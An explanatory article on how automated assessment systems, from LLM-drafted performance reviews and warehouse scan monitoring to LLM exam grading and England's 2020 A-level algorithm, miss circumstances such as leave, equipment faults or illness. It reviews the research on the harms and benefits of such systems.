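# How AI systems that assess people should handle circumstances they cannot observe

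## What automated assessment records and what it misses

Automated assessment is the use of software to judge how well a person works or learns. The software takes in a record of what someone did or produced and returns a score, a written evaluation or a flag that singles the person out for attention, investigation or penalty. Employers use it to review, rank and discipline staff; teachers and testing agencies use it to mark answers. Some systems run on large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, but many are simpler. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, points out that many workplace systems follow fixed if-then rules and never learn from data.

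An automated assessment records only part of a person's situation. A list of completed tasks rarely shows that the worker was ill in March or that the scanner kept failing. A circumstance is a fact about a person's situation, such as illness, leave or faulty equipment, that affected the result. It is unobserved if it is absent from the data the system receives. A score is context-blind when an organisation computes and uses it as if no unobserved circumstance could have affected it.

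### Three kinds of system

Much of the case for automating performance reviews is that they take managers a long time. Angelo (2026), in *CEO of AI-powered performance review firm says annual evaluations weren't designed for*, cites research that found managers spend 210 hours a year on performance management, gathering feedback, documenting performance and writing the evaluation.

Suppose a software company uses a language model to draft its half-yearly reviews. For a support engineer's review, a program gathers data from several systems: the list of tickets she closed, her messages in the team's channels, and the goals she agreed with her manager in January, the main one being to close 120 tickets in 26 weeks. The program sends this data to the model with the company's review template, and the model returns a page of prose, perhaps with a suggested rating. Her manager edits and signs the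 review, then takes it to a meeting where managers compare ratings before the company sets pay.

An employee closed 84 tickets in 26 weeks against a goal of 120, so the model's draft assessment correctly reports that she missed her main goal by 30%. But she was on approved leave for eight of those weeks, and the leave dates are in the HR system, which nobody connected to the model. The goal works out to about 4.6 tickets a week, or about 83 over the 18 weeks she worked, which is one fewer than she closed.

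A grading model works from a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. The teacher supplies the question and the rubric, often with a few answers that people have already marked, and the student's answer is entered as text. The model returns points for each criterion, a total and a comment. The teacher either checks these or releases them straight to the gradebook, where they affect averages and later placement decisions. Suppose a question has three parts, worth 8, 6 and 6 points, and a student answers the first two well and then stops. The model gives 13 out of 20, as would a careful human marker. If the school's laptop froze with fifteen minutes left, a teacher who was in the room would know, but the freeze would not appear in the submitted text. The teacher could consider whether it should change the mark, while anyone grading from the text alone would have no reason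 to.

Office monitoring software typically logs keystrokes, mouse movement and the application in use, starts an idle timer when input stops, and divides active minutes by logged-in minutes to get a productivity score. Someone who spends 90 minutes of an eight-hour day reading a printed contract and discussing it with a colleague loses about 19 points out of 100 despite working the whole time.

Amazon's warehouses monitor physical work in a similar way. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reconstructs the system from two years of ethnographic research, including interviews with 16 workers. Workers scan a badge to log in, and every item, shelf and container has a barcode, so each scan records who handled what and when. From these scans, the system calculates each worker's rate and "time off task". The rate is the number of items handled per hour; workers in online forums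 put the standard for picking at a little over 200 for new staff and 420 in peak season. Time off task starts to matter once the gap between scans passes three to five minutes. Managers can follow both numbers live on a laptop. They ask the worker to explain a gap, and they may accept the explanation, issue a warning or escalate. One interviewee said that more than two hours of unexplained time meant instant termination.

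### How widely employers and schools use them

Estimates vary a lot, mostly because the surveys cover different things, and some of the organisations that paid for them have a commercial interest in the results.

The most direct figure on AI use in performance reviews comes from a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway. In that survey, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (October 2026). On formal adoption, SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 and found that 39% had AI somewhere in their HR function. The most common use was recruiting, at 27%, which doesn't involve assessing existing staff. The two surveys are consistent if many managers paste their notes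 into a chatbot without the HR department having bought anything.

Two résumé websites commissioned the most alarming polls. ResumeTemplates.com's *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026) rests on a July 2026 poll of 1,000 US managers, all of whom already used AI at work and worked in companies with more than 500 employees, so the headline doesn't describe managers in general. An earlier poll of 1,342 managers, commissioned by ResumeBuilder.com, is more relevant to who acts on the output. Proskauer's *Survey of Managers Highlights The Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025) reports that roughly 60% relied on AI for decisions about their direct reports, and 20% let it decide without human input often or all of the time. Proskauer, a law firm, introduces these findings with "if a recent survey is to be believed", and that caution seems warranted. But even at half that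 rate, a manager's signature on a review would be weak evidence that the manager had judged anything.

Good 2026 figures on monitoring are lacking, and the best recent ones are European. Riso and colleagues compare eight surveys from 2021 to 2025. In Eurofound's own 2024 survey, 18% of EU workers said a computer programme monitored their performance to some or a large extent, rising to 35% in financial services. The EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, found that a quarter of workers reported digital supervision of their work and behaviour in 2025, yet only 7% of establishments in its 2024 employer survey said they did this. The most widely cited figure comes from the OECD's employer survey, in which 79% of firms in four EU countries and 90% in the United States had at least one tool for managing workers by software. That count includes programs that only assign shifts. Among the European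 employers, 33% used basic monitoring such as time tracking, and 6% monitored conversations, calls or emails. A fair estimate is that roughly a fifth to a quarter of EU workers have their performance monitored digitally.

Grading is rarer, at least among teachers. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) questioned 545 American schoolteachers in April and May. It found that 62% had used AI in their work and 15% of those users had used it for grading or written feedback, which makes about 9% of all teachers surveyed. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports a figure of 4% for grading, from a poll of 11,500 respondents worldwide by TPT, a marketplace for teaching materials. The uses it lists add up to less than 100%, so respondents may have picked only their main one, in which case the true figure is at least 4%. Walton Family Foundation (2025),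 reporting a poll with Gallup, gives a higher figure of 16% among teachers who used AI at least monthly. None of these polls covers the scoring engines that testing agencies run on standardised exams.

Teachers who do grade this way mostly work out the rules themselves. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,069 US public school teachers in early 2026, and 58% said they received no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

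### Four kinds of unobserved circumstance

A builder who learns that the system "lacks context" has not learned what to fix. That depends on where the missing fact is.

Automated assessment misses circumstances that nobody recorded. Amazon's warehouse system records scans, so it records nothing while a worker restocks a station or clears empty containers, which workers call indirect labour. One worker who trains new colleagues told Cheon and Erickson that the computer shows a trainer's time as doing nothing until the trainer types in a labour code by hand. Another said that when a conveyor stops, the worker's count of missed targets goes up, though the fault lies with the building. Better analysis of the scans can't recover these facts. Somebody has to record them at the time, with a labour code or a fault log, or ask about them afterwards. This is awkward because the person who has to record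 them is often the one a missing record would hurt, and the system is timing their shift.

Other circumstances are on record, but in another system. The support engineer's employer, for example, approved her leave and stored the dates, then assessed her without them. Connecting the two systems would fix this, and it is the cheapest remedy and the hardest to justify omitting. The connection should share only the dates, because an HR system may also hold the reason for a leave, which a program that drafts reviews doesn't need.

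People also choose to keep some facts private, such as a pregnancy in its first weeks, depression, or a parent with dementia. Connecting more systems will not reveal these, and an employer who looks for them by other means does a new kind of harm. Some employers already collect data that comes close. In EU-OSHA's 2025 survey, as Riso and colleagues report, 7% of workers said their organisation used digital technology to monitor things like heart rate, blood pressure or posture. It is better to let workers choose whether to disclose. An employer can let people report the effect without the cause ("I had about half my usual hours in May"), if that is safe, or can decline to base a penalty on a single bad month.

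The last kind, facts that nobody can infer from the finished work, has grown quickly. The main one is how much of the work an AI tool did. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports a study by Nielsen Media Research in which 63% of 200 senior managers in Singapore said it had become harder to gauge an employee's original contribution. The firm that commissioned the study, monday.com, sells a platform for tracking work, and its regional head recommends keeping the brief, the key decisions and the AI's contribution together as the job goes along. The advice is self-interested, but it is hard to see what else would work. A finished report can read the same whether the employee or the tool found the flaw in the first draft, so the evidence has to come from the process.

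Teachers have reached the same conclusion. In the Ipsos survey, 57% said AI made it harder to assess what students know. Because of AI, 39% now require more work by hand, and 39% require more work in class. Some still try to judge from the finished text. Among teachers who had used AI detection software, about half relied on it at least a little to decide whether work was a student's own, although more than a third of those who gave a view of such software called it unreliable.

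A private fact can later become part of the record. A worker's migraine is private until they book a sick day, which puts it in the HR system. An employer who supplies the AI tool may have logs of its use that include some of what is missing from the finished report, but a log of prompts won't show who noticed that the sales figure was wrong.

### From a correct number to a wrong judgement

These measurements are mostly accurate. The engineer did close 84 tickets, and the student's answer did stop after the second part. The mistake comes at the next step, attribution, which is the explanation someone gives for a result. An internal attribution explains the result by the person's ability or effort, while an external one explains it by the difficulty of the task, luck or the situation.

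Two warehouse pickers each finish 800 items in five hours, a rate of 160 an hour against a standard of 200. The first picked steadily at 160. The second picked at 200 for four hours and spent the fifth beside a stopped conveyor. The first therefore had five hours of exposure, meaning time or opportunity to produce the output that the employer counts, and the second had four. The scans and the arithmetic are correct, but "this worker is slow" may be true of the first picker and is false of the second. Better scanners would not help, because the rate is already accurate and what's missing is the reason it is low.

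In the warehouses, workers have to explain gaps between scans, and managers decide whether the gaps were the workers' fault. Cheon and Erickson's interviews suggest that managers do this unevenly. One worker said managers sometimes believed the explanation and sometimes blamed the worker regardless. Another, whom the system had wrongly logged as on break for an hour, got out of trouble thanks to a decent relationship with management, and remarked that other people might not. A human check is better than none, but the same gap can lead to a cleared record for one worker and a warning for another, depending partly on how well each gets on with the boss.

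A written draft can hide the step from measurement to explanation. When "closed 84 of 120 tickets" becomes "struggled to keep pace with her goals," the wording also attributes the shortfall to the employee, and a manager who reads only the second version may not notice that any choice was made. Language models have their own tendencies in making that choice.

Wrong attributions can also favor the person being assessed. An assessment might credit an employee's skill for the polish of a report that a tool mostly wrote. It might also give a colleague who caught the tool's mistakes no more credit than one who passed them on.

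## What workplace monitoring studies show about harm

A warehouse picker who spends an hour beside a stopped conveyor and then gets a warning for low output may have two complaints. One is about being measured constantly, which could wear her down even if every number came with a correct explanation. The other is about the warning, which she got because her employer's figures left out the stoppage. Researchers have studied the effects of monitoring since the 1980s, but they have done much less work on the effects of leaving out circumstances, so most of the figures people quote about the harm of "algorithmic management" concern monitoring itself.

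An invented example of three warehouses shows how a study could separate the harm of monitoring from the harm of ignoring the reasons for stoppages. Workers answer a stress questionnaire scored out of 100. They average 40 where nobody monitors them, 44 where scanners track them and a fault log excuses stoppages, and 46 where scanners track them without a log. If the workers are otherwise alike, monitoring adds 4 points and ignoring the reasons for stoppages adds 2. A researcher who compares only the first and third warehouses finds a difference of 6 points but can't tell how much each harm contributes. Research on monitoring mostly compares monitored people with unmonitored ones, so at best it measures something like this combined effect.

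### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) statistically combined results from 70 independent samples in earlier studies in their meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. They also compared studies where the monitoring system gave workers feedback with studies where it did not.

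| Outcome | All studies | System gives feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 0.09 | too few studies | too few studies |

The correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress is small. With equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored workers, it means that a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The correlation with performance is almost exactly zero (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.03), although employers usually buy the software to improve performance. Counterproductive behaviour, which includes loafing and wasting the company's resources, goes up slightly with monitoring, even though monitoring is partly meant to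 catch it.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found a somewhat larger correlation with stress (0.19) and a small gain in task performance (0.11) in a preliminary analysis of 73 samples. The gain did not appear in the fuller version the same team published in 2022, so Siegel and colleagues' zero is the better guide. The preliminary analysis is still useful because it sorts the studies by the purpose people were given for the monitoring. Task performance was better under monitoring for safety or administrative reasons (0.20) and no better under monitoring with no stated purpose (−0.05). The correlation with stress ranged only from 0.15 to 0.19 across the purposes they could compare. Ravid and colleagues conclude that people find monitoring stressful whatever its characteristics, which goes a little too far because none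 of the studies of monitoring for training and development had measured stress.

Whether monitoring causes stress is less settled than the pooled figures suggest. When Siegel and colleagues split the studies by setting, the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in the field and 0.00 in the laboratory. Almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, which can show causation. All but three of the field studies compared existing groups or correlated people's answers with each other, and those designs can't show causation.

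Siegel and colleagues think the laboratory studies underestimate the effect, and they may well be right. In one study they mention, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, with no jobs at risk. But much of the field research took place in call centres, which monitor workers heavily and are also stressful for other reasons. Monitoring probably does add some stress in real jobs, but a precise estimate would be unwise. Half the studies also date from 2009 or earlier, long before language models could draft performance reviews.

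The results on performance targets are the most relevant to the question of missing circumstances. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction where it came with a target and −0.08 where it did not, though the confidence intervals for the two groups of studies overlap. An incomplete record starts to matter when someone compares it with a target. The support engineer's missing leave dates, for example, did her no harm until someone compared her tickets with her goal. The difference in correlations would be expected if unadjusted targets hurt people, but also if people just dislike targets. Neither team sorted the studies by whether employers allowed for absences or faulty equipment, so the meta-analyses don't distinguish between these explanations.

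### Why people think algorithmic decisions are unfair

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) reports five experiments on how people react to a personnel decision made by an algorithm, compared with the same decision made by a human. Although an algorithm has no favourites, Newman and colleagues expected people to see it as reductive, turning their work into numbers without considering those numbers in context.

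In the simplest experiment, 199 working adults read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. Some read that managers made the choice and others that an algorithm did, in both cases taking "a variety of factors" into account. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of the managers' decisions at 4.92 and the algorithm's at 4.21, a moderate gap of 0.50 standard deviations. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did, about seven compared with six, but doubted that it gave much weight to things like leadership or attitude.

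The gap was much smaller when Newman and colleagues put a similar question to 1,654 employees of a large university, who read about a possible new process for deciding raises, promotions and layoffs. The algorithm scored 3.35 for fairness and a human resources team 3.52, a difference of 0.11 standard deviations. The criteria made more difference than who applied them. Employees rated a process based on hours worked, project completion and profitability 0.18 standard deviations less fair than one based on leadership, attitudes and potential, whether software or people carried it out. An employer who replaces the software with a manager and a spreadsheet may therefore not solve the problem.

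In the experiment closest to an automated performance review, 197 students read about a sales department where employees record a short video about their year, including the challenges they faced, so that they can "put their performance data in context". Either a manager or an algorithm then evaluates the data and the video. Students rated the algorithm less fair (3.87 against 4.35) and thought it worse at putting the facts in context, even though both had the same material. So adding a comment box to an automated review may make the review more accurate, but employees may not trust it unless they believe their comments will be used.

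In another experiment, participants judged ways of setting bonuses. Letting human staff change the algorithm's figure by up to 10% did little to make the process seem fairer. Participants felt better about a process in which the staff decided and could consult an algorithm if they wished. A 10% limit can indeed be too small to correct for circumstances the algorithm misses. If bonuses are proportional to output and a broken machine cuts an employee's output by a quarter, the algorithm would award her €1,500 instead of €2,000, and the staff could raise that to at most €1,650.

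These experiments were randomised, so they show that attributing a decision to an algorithm lowers its perceived fairness. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found the same with risk assessments that were equally accurate and equally biased. There is weaker evidence that this happens because people think algorithms ignore context. Newman and colleagues measured beliefs about context alongside ratings of fairness, and people who already dislike an algorithm may rate it lower on both. The experiments also don't show that any algorithm ignored context, because they didn't assess real employees. Attitudes may also have changed since 2020, when few people had seen software respond sensibly to a paragraph about their circumstances.

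### The Amazon France case

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in November 2019. In December 2023 it fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains the regulator's objections to three indicators that the company calculated from workers' handheld scanner data.

"Idle time" recorded any period of ten minutes or more in which a scanner was inactive. "Latency under ten minutes" recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes. The third indicator, which Amazon called the "Stow Machine Gun", marked an error when a worker putting items on shelves scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon reasoned that someone scanning that fast had probably skipped a step and might have misplaced the item.

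The CNIL objected that the two measures of inactivity could require workers to account for any interruption, however short. *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the decision, reports that Amazon told the regulator idle time typically had one of three causes: a technical problem, a worker who hadn't mastered the task and needed help, or excessive unauthorised breaks. The scanner recorded the same idle time in each case, and supervisors' dashboards showed all three as a blue bar, so supervisors couldn't tell the causes apart from the display. Yet the first cause calls for a technician, the second for a trainer, and only the third for a conversation about conduct.

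The commentary also reports that Amazon sent workers an "awareness letter" to discuss whether they needed retraining if they built up too much idle time or if their weekly performance fell by more than 10% from the week before. Suppose a picker handles 200 items an hour over a 35-hour week, and the next week works at the same pace but loses four hours to a stopped conveyor. If the system divides her items by all 35 hours, her rate falls to 177, a drop of 11%, and she gets a letter. This example is hypothetical because the published accounts don't cover how Amazon treated stoppages in the weekly figure, which an auditor of such a system should ask about.

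SecurityWeek reported that Amazon said it measured idle time to find and fix supply chain problems quickly, not to control a worker's every movement. But it said it would raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes and turn off the warning for fast scanning.

On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The court noted that the idle-time indicator appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity, and that the latency indicator covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks. It found that the scanning-speed indicator served to catch storage errors and didn't force anyone to work at a particular speed. However, it agreed with the CNIL that Amazon had not justified keeping every indicator for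 31 days, which breached the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That breach was the main basis for the reduced fine.

The case was about how much data an employer may collect and keep. Neither decision settles whether Amazon's managers drew the right conclusions from the indicators. A lawful measurement can still lead to an unfair warning, so the court's ruling changes little for a worker who has a good explanation for a twelve-minute gap.

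The remedies in the case could even make some circumstances harder to recover. The CNIL suggested that weekly totals would be enough to assess workers, and Amazon said it would cut its retention period to seven days. Both changes are good for privacy, but a weekly average of 177 does not show the four hours beside the conveyor, and the detailed scans may be gone when the worker has to explain it three weeks later. An employer can mark stoppages and absences before it calculates the weekly total, then keep the total and the reason for the missing hours and delete the rest, rather than keep every scan for longer.

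### What monitored and disabled workers report

Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024) is the best survey of how monitored workers in the United States are doing. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,273 workers for the survey in July 2024. Among those who said that software tracked their productivity all the time, 46% agreed that they worked faster than was healthy or safe, compared with 15% of those it never tracked. The gap was narrower for anxiety at work (53% against 41%). About 9% of the constantly tracked group had been injured at work in the past year, compared with 4% of the untracked group.

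The differences remained after adjustment for worker and workplace characteristics, but they are still correlations. Employers may monitor dangerous, fast-paced jobs more. The injury figures also rest on few people, since only 7% of the whole sample, about 90 workers, reported an injury. The gap in pace deserves more weight than the other two because it is much larger and there is an obvious way productivity tracking could cause it.

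Workers who thought their employer used monitoring to protect their safety or help them improve showed no clear sign of worse wellbeing, while those who thought it was for discipline did. Ravid and colleagues found that purpose made little difference to stress, but their meta-analysis included no studies that measured stress under developmental monitoring, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Another possible explanation for the survey result is that people who are already unhappy at work are more likely to believe that monitoring is meant for discipline.

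Findings on warehouses are similar. Equitable Growth cites a survey of nearly 1,500 front-line Amazon workers in the United States, who reported high injury rates, pressure to work at an unsafe pace, and more monitoring than in their other jobs. Labour inspectors in Washington state cited Amazon after finding that its practices, including productivity tracking, forced people to work at unsafe speeds, but a judge later cleared the company.

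Surveys of this kind rarely ask whether the employer's system had the facts right. Interviews come closer to addressing that question. Cheon and Erickson's, for example, covered uncounted training time and stopped conveyors. Courts have also examined individual systems, such as Deliveroo's ranking of its riders, which came before an Italian court. These interviews and cases are good evidence that software sometimes penalizes people for circumstances it did not observe, but they don't show how often this happens.

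Disabled workers have more to lose from such a system, because a standard pace or number of breaks is less likely to suit them. *The Intersection of Technology, Disability Rights and Worker Rights*, a US study by National Disability Institute and New Disabled South, draws on 30 interviews, nine focus groups and a national survey, focusing on manufacturing, warehouses, retail and delivery. It found that surveillance pushes people to work faster and discourages them from taking breaks they need, including people with long-term injuries or chronic pain. The two organisations warn that this can lead to further injury and eventually lasting disability. The evidence is mostly testimony, and both organisations campaign on disability, but the mechanism they describe is plausible.

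The usual way to check for errors is to sample flags and see how many were deserved, but this misses harm to workers who avoid being flagged. A packer with chronic back pain might work in a warehouse that flags any gap of ten minutes and need two twelve-minute rests in a shift. If she rests, she gets two flags, and an auditor who looks into them will find that the system missed her condition. If she works through the pain to avoid the flags, the system has still harmed her, but her record is clean and the auditor finds nothing. To detect this harm, an auditor would have to ask workers whether they skip breaks, or compare injuries before and after the employer introduced the threshold.

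Monitoring rates also differ by race and ethnicity. In Equitable Growth's survey, 82% of Black workers and 73% of Hispanic workers reported at least one form of electronic monitoring, compared with 65% of White workers. Equitable Growth attributes the difference to the occupations and industries people work in. If monitored workers in each group faced similar systems, even a system that made mistakes at the same rate for everyone would make them about a larger share of Black workers than of White workers.

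### The case for automated assessment

None of this shows that a manager working without software would do better. Newman and colleagues, whose experiments are often cited against algorithms, review research dating back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 in which simple statistical models beat human experts. The research covers predictions of academic performance, parole violations and success in hiring. They also mention that Google engineers rejected an algorithm for hiring and promotion decisions, although management could show that it was as accurate as the existing process and more efficient.

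A manager may know about an employee's leave and still hold it against her, especially if the two don't get on. A fixed rule that reduces each employee's target for approved leave applies equally to disliked and favoured employees. A fair comparison sets software against the managers a company actually has, with the information and time they get.

Some evidence also suggests that monitoring can help people do better work when it comes with feedback. Carroll's earlier meta-analysis (2006) linked monitoring used to give feedback with higher performance. *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Employee Job Performance*, in *Personnel Psychology*, reports that call quality was better when less time passed between an employee's assessments. Both results are correlations. Siegel and colleagues' estimate for monitoring with feedback is also positive (0.05), but its confidence interval includes zero,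 and this kind of monitoring was associated with the much higher stress shown in the table.

The strongest evidence on this side is a field experiment. *The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong, Jia, Luo and Fang, 2021) compared employees who got performance feedback from an AI system with employees who got it from human managers. The AI's feedback improved performance more. Telling employees that their feedback came from AI reduced performance, though less among those who had been at the company longer. The experiment shows cause and effect in a real workplace, which most of the field research on stress does not.

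That result is still evidence of a benefit, even though the system probably missed some people's circumstances. But a higher average doesn't prove that the omissions did no harm. Suppose AI feedback raises output by 5% for 95 of 100 employees, while the other five, whose equipment was faulty, get misplaced criticism and produce 20% less. If all 100 started with the same output, average output still rises by 3.75%. An experimenter who reports only the average has found a real benefit but can't tell from it that five employees did worse.

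How much those five lose depends largely on what the employer does with the output. If the software suggests a new way to open a call, and the advice doesn't fit because the employee's headset was cutting out, she can ignore it. If the same analysis lowers her rating, it may cost her part of a year's bonus, and she may never learn that the headset was the reason. Tong and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for using AI to coach people, but much weaker evidence for letting the same system decide their pay.

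## What scoring without context has done in education

Exams are better than warehouses for testing how well software judges the record it receives, because two people can mark the same script independently. A researcher can then check whether the software's mark differs from theirs by more than their marks differ from each other.

### How well language models grade the work itself

The best models pass that test. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) used a university computer vision exam taken by 570 students, with programming tasks worth 35 points. Two people independently marked every script, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which received each question with its rubric, a reference solution and the student's code, came within 1.64 points of the average of the two human marks.

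That comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because averaging two graders' scores cancels part of their error. If the graders give 24 and 28 and the model gives 26, its error against the average is zero, though it is two points from each grader. Habibullah and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, comparing the model's distance from each human with the humans' distance from each other. Gemini 3 Flash still did better than a human grader, by about half a point. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly level with one, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was about a point worse.

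Human marks also depend partly on which graders a student gets. The exam's graders worked in ten fixed pairs, and the average disagreement within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. A student who dislikes machine marking might still prefer it to a pair of graders who disagree widely.

The good results depend on the instructions. When Habibullah and colleagues told the models to grade harshly, 14 of the 17 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) failed badly, and a few gave almost every student zero. The instruction "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly" caused much of this. For some of the answers that got zero, the model's written explanation still listed the partial credit the student had earned. The models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic graded this exam more harshly but did not fail in this way.

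On a second exam, with 1,038 students, the same harsh instructions made seven of the 17 open models more accurate, because those models had been too generous. An instructor therefore can't predict the effect of a wording change from results on someone else's exam. Training small open models on about 3,900 human-marked answers largely removed the problem on both exams.

A ban on partial credit is also crude because it ignores why code fails. A student who misunderstood the method gets no credit, and neither does a student whose code failed because the exam server had the wrong version of a library. The models in this study never ran the code, so they had to judge whether it would work by reading it.

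Results in other subjects are more mixed. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with three instructors on 1,200 short answers, each a command or two. The best model's agreement with the instructors was 0.888 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement fell as the questions got more complex. A detailed rubric made more difference than the choice of model.

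Results were worse in mathematics. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, tested six models on about 28 students' answers to a discrete mathematics exam. Their original prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and the models withheld credit for reasoning that was partly right. A more generous prompt cut the average error of Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam totals from 12.66 points to 8.00, but the correlation between its totals and the human graders' fell from 0.58 to 0.34. An instructor who looked only at the average error would have picked the prompt that ranked students less like the human graders did. Both correlations are rough because there were so few students, but even 0.58 would be a poor basis for deciding who passes.

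### What agreement on the page leaves out

Some of the disagreement comes from things the human graders know about the course. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared grading by teaching assistants at a US university with grading by a pipeline built on OpenAI's o3-mini, using 30 students' answers to a proof question with five linked parts. The model chose the same rubric category as the graduate assistants for every answer to the first part, but for 33% of answers to the last part, where graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 93%.

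The model often found a real mistake but judged it more severely than the assistants did. It marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor's solution. The assistants considered what a student was evidently trying to do and how an early mistake affected later parts. If a student gets a sign wrong in part A and reasons correctly from the wrong result through part E, many teachers would deduct once for the sign, while a grader who compares each part with the reference solution would deduct five times.

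The 33% comes from one question, 30 students and a fairly old, small model, so it is weak evidence of what a current model would score. A better model may well follow a mistake through five parts, but any model would still need someone to write down that this lecturer lets students skip the routine algebra. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest making such conventions explicit and editable, which takes little effort and would also help new teaching assistants.

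A student's circumstances are harder to observe than a course's conventions. None of these studies could have detected that the model lacked this information, because the human graders were also judging only the submitted work. For example, a student who would normally get 30 out of 35 might lose a third of the exam because her laptop froze. Two graders give her unfinished script 17 and 19, and the model gives it 18, which is the graders' average, so the study records an error of zero. All three marks are fair descriptions of the script, but they are 11 to 13 points below what she would normally get.

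An exam office may reasonably want work scored without context. Many universities hide students' names from graders, who can react to who a student is, and deal with illness or a failed laptop through a separate process. That works if somebody runs the separate process before the mark counts. An AI system's low error rate against human graders is a reason to trust its marking, but doesn't justify sending the mark straight to the gradebook.

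### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. They included A-levels, the exams at 18 on which most university offers depend. A-level grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had advised holding the exams with social distancing. Ministers instead told it to produce grades from teachers' assessments, and to adjust those grades so that national results didn't rise excessively. Ofqual did this with a statistical model far simpler than today's AI, and published an unusually full account of how the model worked.

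For each student in each subject, schools submitted the grade teachers thought the student would most likely have got and the student's rank among classmates. There were strong reasons not to simply award the teachers' grades. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), doing so would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so students at cautious schools would have lost out.

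Ofqual illustrates its model with a school that has 35 students taking a subject. For the share of them who should get a B or higher, the calculation goes like this:

1. Start with the school's past results. Over three years, 38 of its 89 students in the subject got a B or higher, which is 42.7%.
2. Compare this year's class with earlier ones, using GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. A national table shows how students with similar GCSE results went on to do at A-level. It predicts a B or higher for 38.3% of the school's past students and 43.7% of this year's, a rise of 5.4 points.
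3. Reduce that rise if some GCSE records are missing. The school has records for 31 of the 35 students, or 89%, so the model counts 89% of the rise, or 4.8 points.
4. Add the two together: 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%.
5. Hand out the grades by rank. Since 47.5% of 35 is 16.6, the top 17 students get a B or higher.

Repeating this for every grade gives the whole class its results:

| Grade | Past students at this grade or higher | Prediction for 2020 | Ranks that get this grade |
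|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 7.9% | 1–3 |
| A | 19.1% | 22.7% | 4–8 |
| B | 42.7% | 47.5% | 9–17 |
| C | 74.2% | 79.1% | 18–28 |
| D | 88.8% | 92.3% | 29–32 |
| E | 95.5% | 96.9% | 33–34 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 35 |

Finally, the exam boards spread students along a common scale of marks and moved the national grade boundaries until the overall results matched the predictions. This could move students near a boundary up or down a grade.

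This calculation used the teachers' rankings but not the grades they had submitted. The student ranked 35th starts with a U because four of the school's 89 earlier students got one. Her teacher may have been sure she would pass, but a ranking cannot show that the weakest student in the class is still good enough to pass.

The same thing happens at the top. Suppose a class has 30 students with complete GCSE records, at a school where nobody has got an A* in three years. The class is just like earlier ones except that one student with outstanding GCSEs has replaced one with middling GCSEs. In Ofqual's example table, 36.1% of students with the best GCSEs got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the middle. Her arrival raises the predicted share of A* grades by 35.6 ÷ 30, or about 1.2 percentage points, which is roughly a third of one student and rounds to zero. Her teachers can rank her first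 but can't show how far ahead she is, so she gets an A at best unless the national boundaries move in her favour. If she had been ill at 16 and had middling GCSEs herself, the predicted share would not have risen at all.

Ofqual correctly stressed that a student's own GCSEs did not dictate her grade, but in her case that was part of the problem. Tables like these, which are also used to calculate teachers' value-added scores, can predict the results of a large group quite well, but not which of its members will be the exception.

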